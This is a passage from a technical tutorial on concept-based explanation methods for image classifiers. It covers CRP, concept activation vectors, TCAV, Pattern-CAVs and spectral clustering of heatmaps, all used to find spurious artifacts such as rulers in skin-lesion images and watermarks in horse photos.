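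The method can also start from the channel's own activations instead of a class score. The resulting heatmap shows where the channel detected its pattern, whether or not the detection affected that score. A heatmap that starts from the class score shows where the detection counted for or against that class.

### Choosing example images

A conditional heatmap doesn't identify what its channel responds to. The name "ruler channel" was easy to justify in the small network because the formula for $h_2$ is known, but the channels of a trained network aren't labeled.

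The usual way to find out is activation maximization, which in its simplest form ranks a collection of images by how strongly they activate the channel. The channel has an activation $z_i$ at each position $i$, so an image $x$ can score highly by activating it in many places or very strongly in one:

$$T^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x), \qquad T^{\text{act}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i z_i(x).$$

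Relevance Maximization (RelMax) ranks the images by the channel's relevance to a prediction instead:

$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta), \qquad T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid \theta).$$

The two rankings can differ because a channel's effect on the output depends on how later layers use its activation. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$ from two channels, and that these channels affect the output only through this neuron. An image with $a_1 = 8$ and $a_2 = 9$ activates both channels strongly, but the neuron's output is zero, so neither channel has any relevance. An image with $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$ gives an output of 2. Activation maximization would choose the first image to illustrate the first channel because $a_1$ is higher there, even though the channel has no effect on the output for that image.

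Activation and relevance also differ in real networks. In one channel of a ResNet (a network with skip connections), Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between each neuron's average activation and its average relevance. For a single strongly active neuron, the correlation across images was 0.55.

One channel in VGG16 looks very different depending on whether its example images are chosen by activation or by relevance. The images that activate it most show brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. By relevance, the top three classes are alligator, limousine and crocodile, and most of the pictures are grey. The channel seems to detect coarse patterns, which the network uses mainly to recognize reptile skin. In the most relevant alligator picture, it accounts for 5.1% of the layer's absolute relevance and ranks second among the channels. In the picture that activates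 it most, an ambulance, it accounts for 0.8% and ranks 27th.

RelMax also depends less on whether one takes the sum or the maximum. For another VGG16 channel, three of the four formulas select underwater and seaside scenes, while the maximum activation mostly selects the legs of long-haired dogs. Stability does not prove that the examples are right, and Achtibat and colleagues say it is hard to measure which method explains a concept better. They recommend looking at both sets of images, which seems sensible when searching for artifacts because RelMax can leave out a pattern that the channel detects but that did not matter in the available images.

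Relevance is computed for a particular class, so RelMax can produce a separate set of examples for each class without labels. Activation maximization gives the same examples for every class unless someone first sorts the images by class.

### Naming a concept

A person still has to look at the examples and decide what they have in common. To make this easier, Achtibat and colleagues crop each image to the area that can affect the channel's most active neuron. They then compute a heatmap for the channel and black out the parts of the image where it falls below 40% of its maximum.

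Cropping and masking the example images can change which feature a channel seems to respond to. In one set of examples, a bird has a striking red dot on its head and a drill gives off a blue spark, but the heatmaps show that the channel responded to the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like trails of the sparks. Achtibat and colleagues admit in a footnote that the full pictures had misled them.

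Even with good examples, a concept's name is a human judgement and may be too narrow, too broad or wrong. A wrong name matters a great deal if the next step is to declare the concept an artifact. The relevance values don't depend on the name, so it is worth keeping the channel number and example images with the name.

### Channels that respond alike

Two channels with similar example images may look redundant. To find groups of such channels, Achtibat and colleagues ran each channel's example images through the network and compared the activation maps of every pair of channels by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap.

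One group of channels in a VGG16 network responded to buttons and small tiles. On a picture of a remote control, four of these channels activated in partly the same places, but their relevance differed. The two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", the channel for rectangular computer keys counted against it, and the fourth had no relevance. On a picture of a laptop, the channel for computer keys counted in favour of "laptop" and the two for round buttons counted against it. The fourth channel was relevant for typewriter keyboards.

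Merging these channels into one "button" concept would have hidden a distinction that the network uses to tell the classes apart. Merging channels that all seem to detect rulers could also hide a difference, since some may respond to the tick marks and others to straight edges that also occur elsewhere.

### Mapping a single prediction

The analysis of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, combines the heatmaps and the examples. The ordinary heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered, and heatmaps for other bird species also highlight the head.

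Achtibat and colleagues examined the most relevant channels in one layer. They named two of them "dots", and others "red spot", "black eyes" and "elongated dots and stripes". The conditional heatmaps place the dots on the bird's torso, the stripes on its wings, and the red spot and black eyes on its head. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, even though the ordinary heatmap highlights the head.

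A concept atlas, which takes seconds to produce, shows this information in one picture. It divides the image into superpixels (small areas of similar neighbouring pixels) and computes the regional sum $R_{\mathcal{I}}(x \mid \theta)$ for every channel in each one. It then colours each superpixel according to the channel with the largest sum and overlays dots in the colour of the channel with the second-largest sum.

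In the atlas for the flicker, "red spot" is the second most relevant concept in the tail because the tail feathers contain a red stripe. All the masked examples for that channel are red, so "red" might be a better name.

CRP can also break a concept down into simpler ones from the layer below. The relevance that channel $j$ passes to channel $i$ is the sum over all positions in both layers:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{u,v} \sum_{p,q} R_{(u,v,i) \leftarrow (p,q,j)}(x \mid \theta),$$

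where $(p,q)$ is a position in the upper layer and $(u,v)$ a position in the lower one. Repeating this for the most relevant lower channels gives a composition graph, whose arrows are thicker where more relevance flows.

Achtibat and colleagues drew such a graph for a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. They started from a VGG16 channel they call "animal on branch". Its relevance flowed to lower channels for horizontal wood, brown and knobby textures, colourful feathers, and threads. The graph applies only to this picture. A furry animal on a branch could activate the same channel through different lower channels, and a graph drawn from the network's weights alone would not distinguish the two cases.

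### Segmentation and object detection

Some networks also locate objects, either by assigning a class to every pixel (segmentation) or by drawing a box around each object (object detection). Ordinary heatmaps add little here because they tend to look like the network's output. For example, the heatmap for a bus is roughly bus-shaped.

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adapts CRP to segmentation and object detection as L-CRP, which changes only where relevance starts. For a detector, relevance starts from the class score of one chosen box. For segmentation, each pixel that the network assigned to the chosen class starts with a relevance of 1, and every other pixel starts with 0. Relevance can also start from part of an object, such as the wheels of a bus.

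To check whether the relevant channels mattered, Dreyer and colleagues set channels to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant, and measured how fast the output fell. They tested four networks, in several layers and on 100 predictions. Ranking channels by relevance produced a steeper fall than ranking by activation in every network and under every LRP rule they tried. Plain gradients also did better than activation, and did best on one network, so the result supports using measures tied to the output rather than LRP specifically.

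L-CRP can measure how much a concept relies on the background because the object's outline or bounding box is known. A channel's context score is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object, averaged over images. The score ranges from 0, when all of this relevance lies on the object, to 1, when it all lies in the background.

Activation maps exaggerate this score. If a picture contains several giraffes and only one is being explained, the channel for giraffe skin activates on all of them, and the others count as background. To check the score, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with noise or flat colour and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The typical gap between this measure and the context score was 0.40 with activation maps and 0.17 with L-CRP heatmaps. The correlations improved only slightly, from 0.50–0.71 to 0.55–0.80, so L-CRP improves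 the size of the score more than the ranking of the channels.

The method revealed that YOLOv6, an object detector, used features of dogs when it detected frisbees. When the researchers digitally removed the dog from one picture, the detector missed the frisbee. They also switched off the dog channels, which lowered the frisbee score by about 6% on pictures with a dog and had no significant effect on pictures without one. A reduction of 6% is fairly small, so the dog probably tips the balance only when the detector is already unsure. (Removing the dog also changes more than the channels the researchers switched off.)

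In the training data, 97% of the pictures with a surfboard also contain a person, but only 5% of those with a person contain a surfboard. Switching off the person channels reduced the surfboard scores more than switching off the surfboard channels reduced the person scores. In some pictures, the network no longer detected the surfboard after just three background channels were switched off. This fits the idea that a network relies on context in proportion to how reliably that context predicted the object during training.

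A context score has to be specific to a class. For example, one YOLOv6 channel responds to a wave-like texture, which appears in blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. Depending on the class, the channel's relevance lies mostly on the object or mostly in the background.

### When a channel isn't a concept

So far, we have treated each channel as one concept. Achtibat and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and accept that it often fails. The VGG16 channel that responds to both cars and reptile skin is *polysemantic*, meaning it detects several unrelated things. Its conditional heatmap correctly shows the relevance that passed through the channel, but the channel's total relevance can't be read as the contribution of either one, and its example images may show only one of them.

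The opposite problem arises when several channels encode the same concept. Each channel may have only modest relevance and rank below a single channel that encodes a less important concept. CRP can handle this by selecting all the concept's channels together, if someone has already identified them.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, split polysemantic channels according to where their input comes from. They assume that each meaning has its own circuit, a set of connected neurons in the lower layers that feeds the channel. For each of the 100 images that activate channel $k$ most, they compute how much every neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed:

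$$R_i = a_i \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}.$$

Each contribution is again gradient times input, computed for the channel's activation instead of a class score. A clustering algorithm then groups images with similar lists of contributions, and each group becomes a "virtual" channel. A new image goes to the group whose average list is closest to its own.

The images for one channel separated into hairy dogs and mazes, and those for another separated into lipstick and boars. Grouping images by their contributions worked better than grouping them by the layer's activations, which reflect everything in the picture. For a channel that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the activations differed depending on whether the picture also contained an aeroplane or a boat, although neither was relevant to the channel.

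The evidence for PURE is still limited. Dreyer and colleagues tested it only in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. They judged the purity of the groups using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, rather than human raters. The number of groups also has to be chosen, and the algorithm will divide a channel in two even if the channel has only one meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders

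A sparse autoencoder replaces the channels altogether. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for any one image:

$$a(x) = \sum_k s_k(x) \, v_k + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_k$ is a direction that combines many neurons, and $s_k(x)$ is its strength in image $x$. The term $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Because few components are active at once, each may represent a single concept.

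Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained autoencoders with 30,000 components on the last layer of CLIP's image network, allowing 64 to be active per image. CLIP's output $y$ measures how well an image matches a text. They estimated the relevance of a component by asking how far $y$ would fall without it:

$$R_k = y - y\big|_{s_k = 0} \approx s_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial s_k}.$$

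Removing components in this order lowered CLIP's output faster than removing them in order of strength or of how well they match the text. But these estimates don't divide up the score as LRP does. Doubling all the activations leaves CLIP's output unchanged, so the estimates for the components, the constant and the error add up to zero.

The autoencoder's components matched 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which activations vary most. Part of that gap exists because principal component analysis can't produce more directions than the layer has neurons. Most of the autoencoder's components were hard to interpret because their example images had little in common. Strong components tended to be clearer (the correlation was 0.75), which helps because the components that matter most to a prediction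 are usually strong.

Dreyer and colleagues also automated the naming of components with a smaller CLIP model, which compares a component's example images with a fixed list of labels and picks the closest match. This saves a lot of manual inspection, but someone still has to choose the labels, and the labelling model may also have learned spurious correlations.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a simpler method to select components. It compares training images with and without a known spurious feature and picks the components that are more active, on average, when the feature is present. This shows that the components encode the feature, but not that the network uses them, and it requires images already sorted by whether they contain the feature. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) argues that a component's meaning does not fully describe it. It introduces a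 second property, "information scope", and measures it in several CLIP models with a Contextual Dependency Score.

The most useful result for finding artifacts comes from images of skin lesions. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of a version of CLIP adapted to dermatology, to recognize melanoma in the ISIC 2019 images. Two of the most influential components responded to a red or pink tint in the background and received, on average, 4.9% and 2.8% of the relevance. A tint has no clear outline, so an ordinary heatmap would probably not have singled it out.

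They then changed the amount of red in the test images. With more red, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier therefore treats red as a sign that a lesion is not melanoma. The test gives weaker evidence about red in the background, because tinting a whole image also changes the colour of the lesion, and redness in the lesion can be a legitimate sign of some melanomas.

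## Concept directions

A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions at once, which someone must then interpret. An investigator who already suspects a particular artifact can instead collect images that contain it and compute the direction that represents it in a layer's activation space. This direction is called a concept activation vector (CAV).

### Why a direction and not a channel

Training doesn't push a network to give each concept its own channel. Each channel starts from a weighted sum of all the channels in the previous layer, so it can detect a ruler from a combination of forty channels as easily as from one.

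A network may also need to represent more concepts than it has channels. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold exponentially many that are nearly at right angles (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025, *Probing the Probes*). The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these extra directions to represent concepts.

A two-channel example shows how superposition could work. Suppose the channels can take negative values and three concepts lie 120 degrees apart, along $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If only the first concept is present, the activations are $(1, 0)$. A later layer can project them onto the three directions, which gives 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU then sets the negative values to zero. The three concepts can share two channels without error as long as only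 one is present at a time. If the first two appear together, each gets a value of 0.5 instead of 1. Sharing therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together, which probably include many artifacts.

It isn't settled how often a concept has its own channel. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite work in which single neurons often matched nameable concepts, and other work in which they were no easier to interpret than random directions. A direction can represent a concept whether or not the concept has its own channel, since a single channel is a direction with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere.

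### Building a CAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced CAVs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect some images that show the concept and some random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and store the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Scale the classifier's weights to length 1 and use them as the CAV.

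The classifier computes $w \cdot a + b$ and assigns an image to the concept set if the result is positive. The weight vector $w$ is at right angles to the boundary between the sets and points towards the concept images. These images don't have to come from the network's training data, and sometimes a few are enough. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to show that a network relied on arms to recognize dumbbells.

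Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if they don't differ in any meaningful way. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and discard a concept if its results don't differ consistently from chance. This removed a misleading result that dots were important for recognizing zebras. But the concept images stay the same in every run, so if all the pictures of rulers also show pale skin, pale skin can influence all 500 CAVs and the test won't reveal it.

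### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

Testing with CAVs (TCAV) measures how a class score changes when the activations move a little in the direction of the concept. Writing $v$ for the CAV and $g_c$ for the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the score for class $c$, the directional derivative is

$$S_c(x) = \nabla g_c(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the images of class $c$ for which this derivative is positive:

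$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S_c(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}.$$

A score near 1 means that the concept raises the class score for almost every image of the class, and a score near 0 means that it lowers the class score for almost all of them. A score of 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on an artifact they created. They wrote captions such as "cab" and "cucumber" on the training pictures and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had learned from the picture itself. For cabs, accuracy without captions was high, and so was the TCAV score for the picture. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores therefore agreed with the accuracy on pictures without captions, although two classes are a small sample.

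TCAV was also applied to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The score for one type of aneurysm was fairly high for the mild grade, although doctors associate that type with a more severe grade. This was consistent with the network's frequent error of grading mild cases as moderate.

The three-input network shows what TCAV leaves out. Its melanoma score is $h_1 + 2h_2$, so the derivative along the ruler direction $(0, 1)$ is 2 for every image, and TCAV is 1 for any set of images. That includes images without a ruler. For the input $(2, 1, 0)$, the ruler channel is off and the whole score of 3 comes from the lesion channel, but the derivative is still 2, because it measures what would happen if $h_2$ were higher. (Adding a faint ruler to this image would not even raise $h_2$. The channel switches on only when the ruler input exceeds 0.5.)

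A classifier can therefore be sensitive to a concept without using it for a given input. Here, multiplying the derivative by the amount of the concept present gives the concept's contribution to the score, which is $2 \times 1 = 2$ for the original input and $2 \times 0 = 0$ for the one without a ruler. These values match the relevance of the ruler channel.

TCAV also uses only the sign of the derivative. If the ruler channel's weight in the melanoma score were 0.002 instead of 2, the TCAV score would still be 1. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the derivative's size into account.

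### When a good separator is a bad direction

Kim and colleagues' method assumes that the direction that best separates the two sets of images is also the direction in which the concept changes the activations. These can be quite different. Let $t$ be 1 if an image contains a ruler and 0 if not, let $d$ be noise that has nothing to do with rulers, and suppose that two channels have the activations

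$$a_1 = t + d, \qquad a_2 = d.$$

Four images show what happens:

| Image | Ruler $t$ | Noise $d$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_1 - a_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Adding a ruler raises $a_1$ by 1 and doesn't change $a_2$, so the concept's direction is $(1, 0)$. But $a_1$ alone can't separate images with a ruler from those without, since it is higher for image B, which has no ruler, than for image C, which has one. A linear classifier uses the second channel to subtract the noise. Its direction, $(1, -1)$, separates the images perfectly but is 45 degrees away from the concept's direction.

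This can hide a real effect or suggest one that doesn't exist. Suppose a class score is $a_1 + a_2$. A ruler raises the score by 1, but the derivative along $(1, -1)$ is zero, so rulers appear to have no effect. If the score is $a_2$ alone, a ruler has no effect, but the derivative along $(1, -1)$ is −1, so rulers appear to lower the score.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose an alternative called the Pattern-CAV. The usual classifier predicts the label from the activations. A Pattern-CAV comes from predicting the activations from the label, one channel at a time:

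$$a_i \approx v_i t + b_i.$$

The slope that fits best, in the sense of least squares, is

$$v_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}.$$

In the example, $\mathrm{cov}(a_1, t) = \mathrm{var}(t) + \mathrm{cov}(d, t)$ and $\mathrm{cov}(a_2, t) = \mathrm{cov}(d, t)$. The noise is independent of the ruler, so $\mathrm{cov}(d, t) = 0$ and the Pattern-CAV is $(1, 0)$, which is the correct direction.

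For a yes-or-no label the formula becomes simpler still. Let $p$ be the share of images with the concept, and let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the mean activations with and without it. The overall mean is $p\mu^+ + (1-p)\mu^-$, so

$$\mathrm{cov}(a, t) = p\mu^+ - p\,[\,p\mu^+ + (1-p)\mu^-\,] = p(1-p)(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

The variance of $t$ is $p(1-p)$, which cancels and leaves

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

The Pattern-CAV is the difference between the two group means. In the table, the means are $(2.5, 1.5)$ with a ruler and $(1.5, 1.5)$ without, so the difference is again $(1, 0)$.

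Classifier weights also change in the wrong direction when a channel's scale changes. If one channel's values were ten times larger, a ruler in the image would change them by ten times as much, and the channel's entry in the Pattern-CAV would grow by the same factor. In a logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, the channel's weight would shrink to a tenth. Rescaling the activations first helps, but people often skip this step.

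#### How well Pattern-CAVs work

Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of CAV on artifacts they inserted themselves. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups. They also generated pictures of synthetic birds in ten classes, each defined by a single body part, such as the wings or the beak. Because they could produce every image with and without the concept, they could measure the true direction as the difference between the two sets of activations.

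Pattern-CAVs were closer to the true direction in every convolutional layer of VGG16 and on all three datasets. CAVs from a support vector machine (SVM), the most commonly used linear classifier for this purpose, separated the images better. The comparison somewhat favors Pattern-CAVs, because a difference between group means estimates the average true direction as the researchers define it. But an investigator also wants that average when the goal is to learn how the timestamp affects the network.

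The synthetic birds also test TCAV, because a network can recognize each class only by its defining part. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. Pattern-CAVs reached the largest possible distance from 0.5 on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the classifier-based CAVs did not. On ResNet18 every method reached it, even though their maps located the concepts poorly. The network's design may explain these scores, because only averaging and one linear layer follow the last convolutional block in a ResNet. The derivative there is the same for every image, so the TCAV score is almost certain to be 0 or 1 whatever the direction, and both count as a perfect result.

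Pahde and colleagues also found that pattern-CAVs worked better in most of their attempts to make a network ignore an inserted artifact. They suggest, however, that classifier-based CAVs may be better for deciding whether an image contains a concept.

### False-positive CAVs

The derivation of the Pattern-CAV assumed that the noise is independent of the concept, but real concepts usually occur together with other features. If the noise in the two-channel example is high ($d = 3$) in three out of four images with a ruler but in only one out of four without, the group means differ by $(2.5, 1.5)$, and the Pattern-CAV points 31 degrees away from the ruler's own direction. The separator $(1, -1)$ still works perfectly, but only because the second channel measures the noise exactly. In a real layer, with far more activations than example images, a classifier can separate the training images in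 many ways, some of which rely on features that merely occur with the concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues devised a way to show how much this matters. They used a ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, with 50 images containing each object and 50 without it. For horses, for example, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train an ordinary linear classifier to recognize images with horses from the layer's activations.
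2. Run it on more images without horses until it has wrongly classified 50 of them as containing a horse.
3. Train a second classifier to separate these 50 mistakes from other images without horses.

The weights of the second classifier are a false-positive CAV. This classifier was trained without any images of horses, but it can still be tested on them. Over all 148 concepts, false-positive CAVs had an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary CAVs and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV was 0.62. The CAVs for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

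The experiment strongly suggests that accuracy is poor evidence that a CAV represents its concept. It doesn't show that 62% of an ordinary CAV is spurious, because the second classifier learns from the first one's mistakes and so was bound to resemble it. Some of those mistakes may also involve real features of horses, such as legs and fur in a picture of a cow.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to use alongside accuracy. Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds they have replaced with unrelated ones, so a horse no longer comes with a pasture. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the classifier's output that falls on the object itself. Augmentation robustness measures how little the CAV responds to changes that leave the concept intact, such as mirroring the image, removing its colour or replacing its background.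 If $\Delta a$ is the resulting change in the activations and $v$ has length 1, the robustness is

$$R = 1 - \text{mean}\left(\frac{|v \cdot \Delta a|}{\lVert \Delta a \rVert}\right).$$

They tested several kinds of CAV. One of these, the Segmentation-CAV, learns from outlines of the object instead of a yes-or-no label.

| Type of CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
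| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Pattern-CAV | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Segmentation-CAV | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

With new backgrounds, the first two do little better than guessing. Some of that drop may be because the pasted images look unnatural, but the low segmentation scores also suggest that the CAVs depend heavily on the surroundings. The robustness values are harder to interpret, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any change, so a meaningless CAV would score close to 1.

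Pattern-CAVs come last on all three alignment measures in the table, which seems to contradict the results on timestamps and brightened X-rays. The results probably differ because software can add a timestamp to any picture, whereas horses tend to stand in pastures. Averaging removes whatever is unrelated to the concept but keeps whatever usually accompanies it. More images of the same kind don't help. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that more data hardly improved Pattern-CAVs, although it did improve classifiers. When searching for artifacts, the choice of example images is therefore at least as important as the formula. If most of the ruler images show melanomas and most of the others show moles, the difference between the means will also reflect much of the difference between melanomas and moles.

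The position of a feature can also distort a CAV. Kim and colleagues' procedure gives each channel a separate weight at every position in the layer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their CAV for buildings relied on the upper corners of the image, probably because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Using one weight per channel for all positions reduced this reliance and raised average accuracy from 0.83 to 0.85. A single weight per channel also makes sense for a ruler, which may lie on any side of the lesion.

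### Ranking images and locating the concept

A CAV can help find more images with the same artifact. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues give each image a bias score, which measures how far its activations extend in the direction of the CAV:

$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = v \cdot a(x).$$

Someone inspects the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels of those that contain the artifact, and computes a new CAV from the corrected labels. Repeating this can turn a handful of examples into a much larger set.

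A separator suits this task. In the two-channel example, the direction $(1, -1)$ gives images A to D scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which ranks them perfectly. The concept's own direction $(1, 0)$ gives 0, 3, 1 and 4, so image B ranks above image C even though only C of the two has a ruler. Pahde and colleagues therefore used SVMs when they measured how well bias scores retrieve artifacts.

A high bias score is evidence that the model encodes a concept, but it doesn't show that the model uses the concept to classify images. A variant replaces the layer's activations with its relevance scores for a chosen class, which helps when a concept is an artifact for only some classes.

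To locate the concept within an image, Pahde and colleagues start LRP in the middle of the network. They set the relevance of the layer to the elementwise product of its activations and the CAV,

$$R_l(x) = a(x) \circ v,$$

and pass it back to the pixels as usual. The entries of this product add up to $v \cdot a(x)$, so LRP now divides the bias score among the pixels instead of a class score. For the input $(2, 1, 1)$ in the three-input network, the channels have activations of 3 and 1, and the ruler direction $(0, 1)$ leaves a starting relevance of $(0, 1)$. Under the basic rule, the ruler gets 2 and darkness gets −1.

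These values are half those in the conditional heatmap for melanoma, because the ruler channel counts twice in the melanoma score. For a direction with a single channel, the method is the same as starting CRP from that channel's activations, so the heatmap again shows what the channel detects, not how the classifier uses it.

### Directions found without labels

Sometimes nobody has example images because nobody knows what the artifact is. Matrix factorization can then suggest directions from the activations alone. If each row of a matrix $A$ holds the activations for one image, the method looks for two smaller matrices with

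$$A \approx SV.$$

Each row of $V$ is a direction, and each row of $S$ gives the amount of each direction in one image. Principal component analysis subtracts the average activations, then finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Non-negative matrix factorization allows no negative numbers in $S$ or $V$, so it can only add directions together, not subtract them, to represent an image's activations.

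However, neither method uses information about artifacts, so none of the directions has to match one. Principal component analysis of images A to D gives approximately the directions $(0.73, 0.69)$ and $(0.69, -0.73)$. The first accounts for 97% of the variation, nearly all of it noise, and neither is close to the ruler's direction $(1, 0)$. An artifact that appears in few images, or changes the activations only slightly, contributes little to the total variation and is easy to miss.

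Non-negative factorization with two directions finds $(1, 0)$ here, but only because image C contains a ruler and no noise. If the noise were 1 or 4 instead of 0 or 3, many pairs of directions would fit the four images perfectly, and nothing would favour the pair that includes the ruler.

Neuhaus and colleagues searched for spurious features in ImageNet classifiers. To limit the work of inspecting directions by hand, they kept only the top 128 principal components and ranked them by how confidently the network classified images along each one.

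### Entangled directions and the choice of layer

Directions for different concepts may overlap. Suppose the ruler direction is $(1, 0)$ and the dark pigment direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If an image contains an amount $r$ of ruler and $m$ of pigment, its ruler bias score is $r + 0.6m$. A heavily pigmented lesion with no ruler ($r = 0$, $m = 2$) therefore scores 1.2, higher than the score of 1 for an unpigmented lesion with a ruler ($r = 1$, $m = 0$).

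Overlap also affects the network's decisions. If the melanoma score measures pigment along $(0.6, 0.8)$, adding a ruler raises the score by 0.6, even if rulers and melanomas never appeared together in training. Removing the ruler direction from the activations also removes part of the pigment signal.

Kim and colleagues expect this kind of overlap between related concepts, such as brown and black hair. They suggest training a relative CAV, which separates images of one concept from images of the other instead of from random images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took an ordinary CAV and subtracted the part it shares with its false-positive CAV. Roads and vegetation were then much less prominent in the pictures they generated to show what the CAV for cars responded to.

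Subtraction makes sense if the overlap comes from the example images, as it does when most of the cars are on roads. It is less suitable when the network stores two concepts in overlapping directions. For instance, making the pigment direction perpendicular to the ruler direction would change it from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1)$, which no longer describes how pigment changes the activations.

The best layer depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could recognize colours from the activations of any layer, but recognized objects and people better in later layers. The layer with the highest accuracy is not necessarily the best choice, because an accurate CAV may still be poorly aligned with its concept, as false-positive CAVs show. In the layer that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used, moving the activations towards "dog" raised the predictions for dog breeds about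 70% of the time. In several other late layers, it had no clear effect. They attribute this to poor alignment rather than poor separability, because concepts generally become easier to separate in later layers.

The best layer for finding images with an artifact isn't always the best for locating the artifact within them. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) lists the layer, the concept examples and the dataset used for probing as choices that can each change the explanation of the same network.

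Anders and colleagues model an artifact at the layer where its representation is most distinct. If one can add the artifact to clean images, one can compare the CAV at each layer with the change the artifact causes there. This tests the direction itself, not just how well it sorts images. A timestamp or a ruler is fairly easy to add, but a difference between scanners that nobody knows how to reproduce is much harder.

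## Searching for unknown artifacts

Computing a CAV requires example images of a suspected artifact. When nobody suspects a particular artifact, search methods can group the explanations of thousands of images, so that an investigator only has to inspect a few examples from each group.

### Clustering heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarizes the statistics of many small areas of an image. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, and both recognized horses accurately. The LRP heatmap for the network highlighted the horse and rider, but the one for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a watermark naming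 their source.

Cutting out the watermark greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

This discovery still depended on someone looking at individual heatmaps. To automate most of the search, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy):

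1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar they are to one another and group them by spectral clustering.
4. Inspect the groups that stand apart, along with the original images.

Spectral clustering treats the heatmaps as points joined by links, with stronger links between similar heatmaps. Let $A_{ij}$ be the strength of the link between heatmaps $i$ and $j$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $A$. The algorithm computes the eigenvalues of

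$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}.$$

Every group with no links to the rest adds an eigenvalue of 0, and a group with only weak links adds a small one. A large jump between neighbouring eigenvalues, called an eigengap, therefore suggests how many groups there are.

Suppose two heatmaps highlight the horse and two highlight the watermark. The links have strength 1 within each pair and 0.05 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. If all four heatmaps were equally similar, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, which would indicate a single group. The eigenvector for 0.18 has one sign for the horse pair and the opposite sign for the watermark pair, so it shows which heatmaps belong together.

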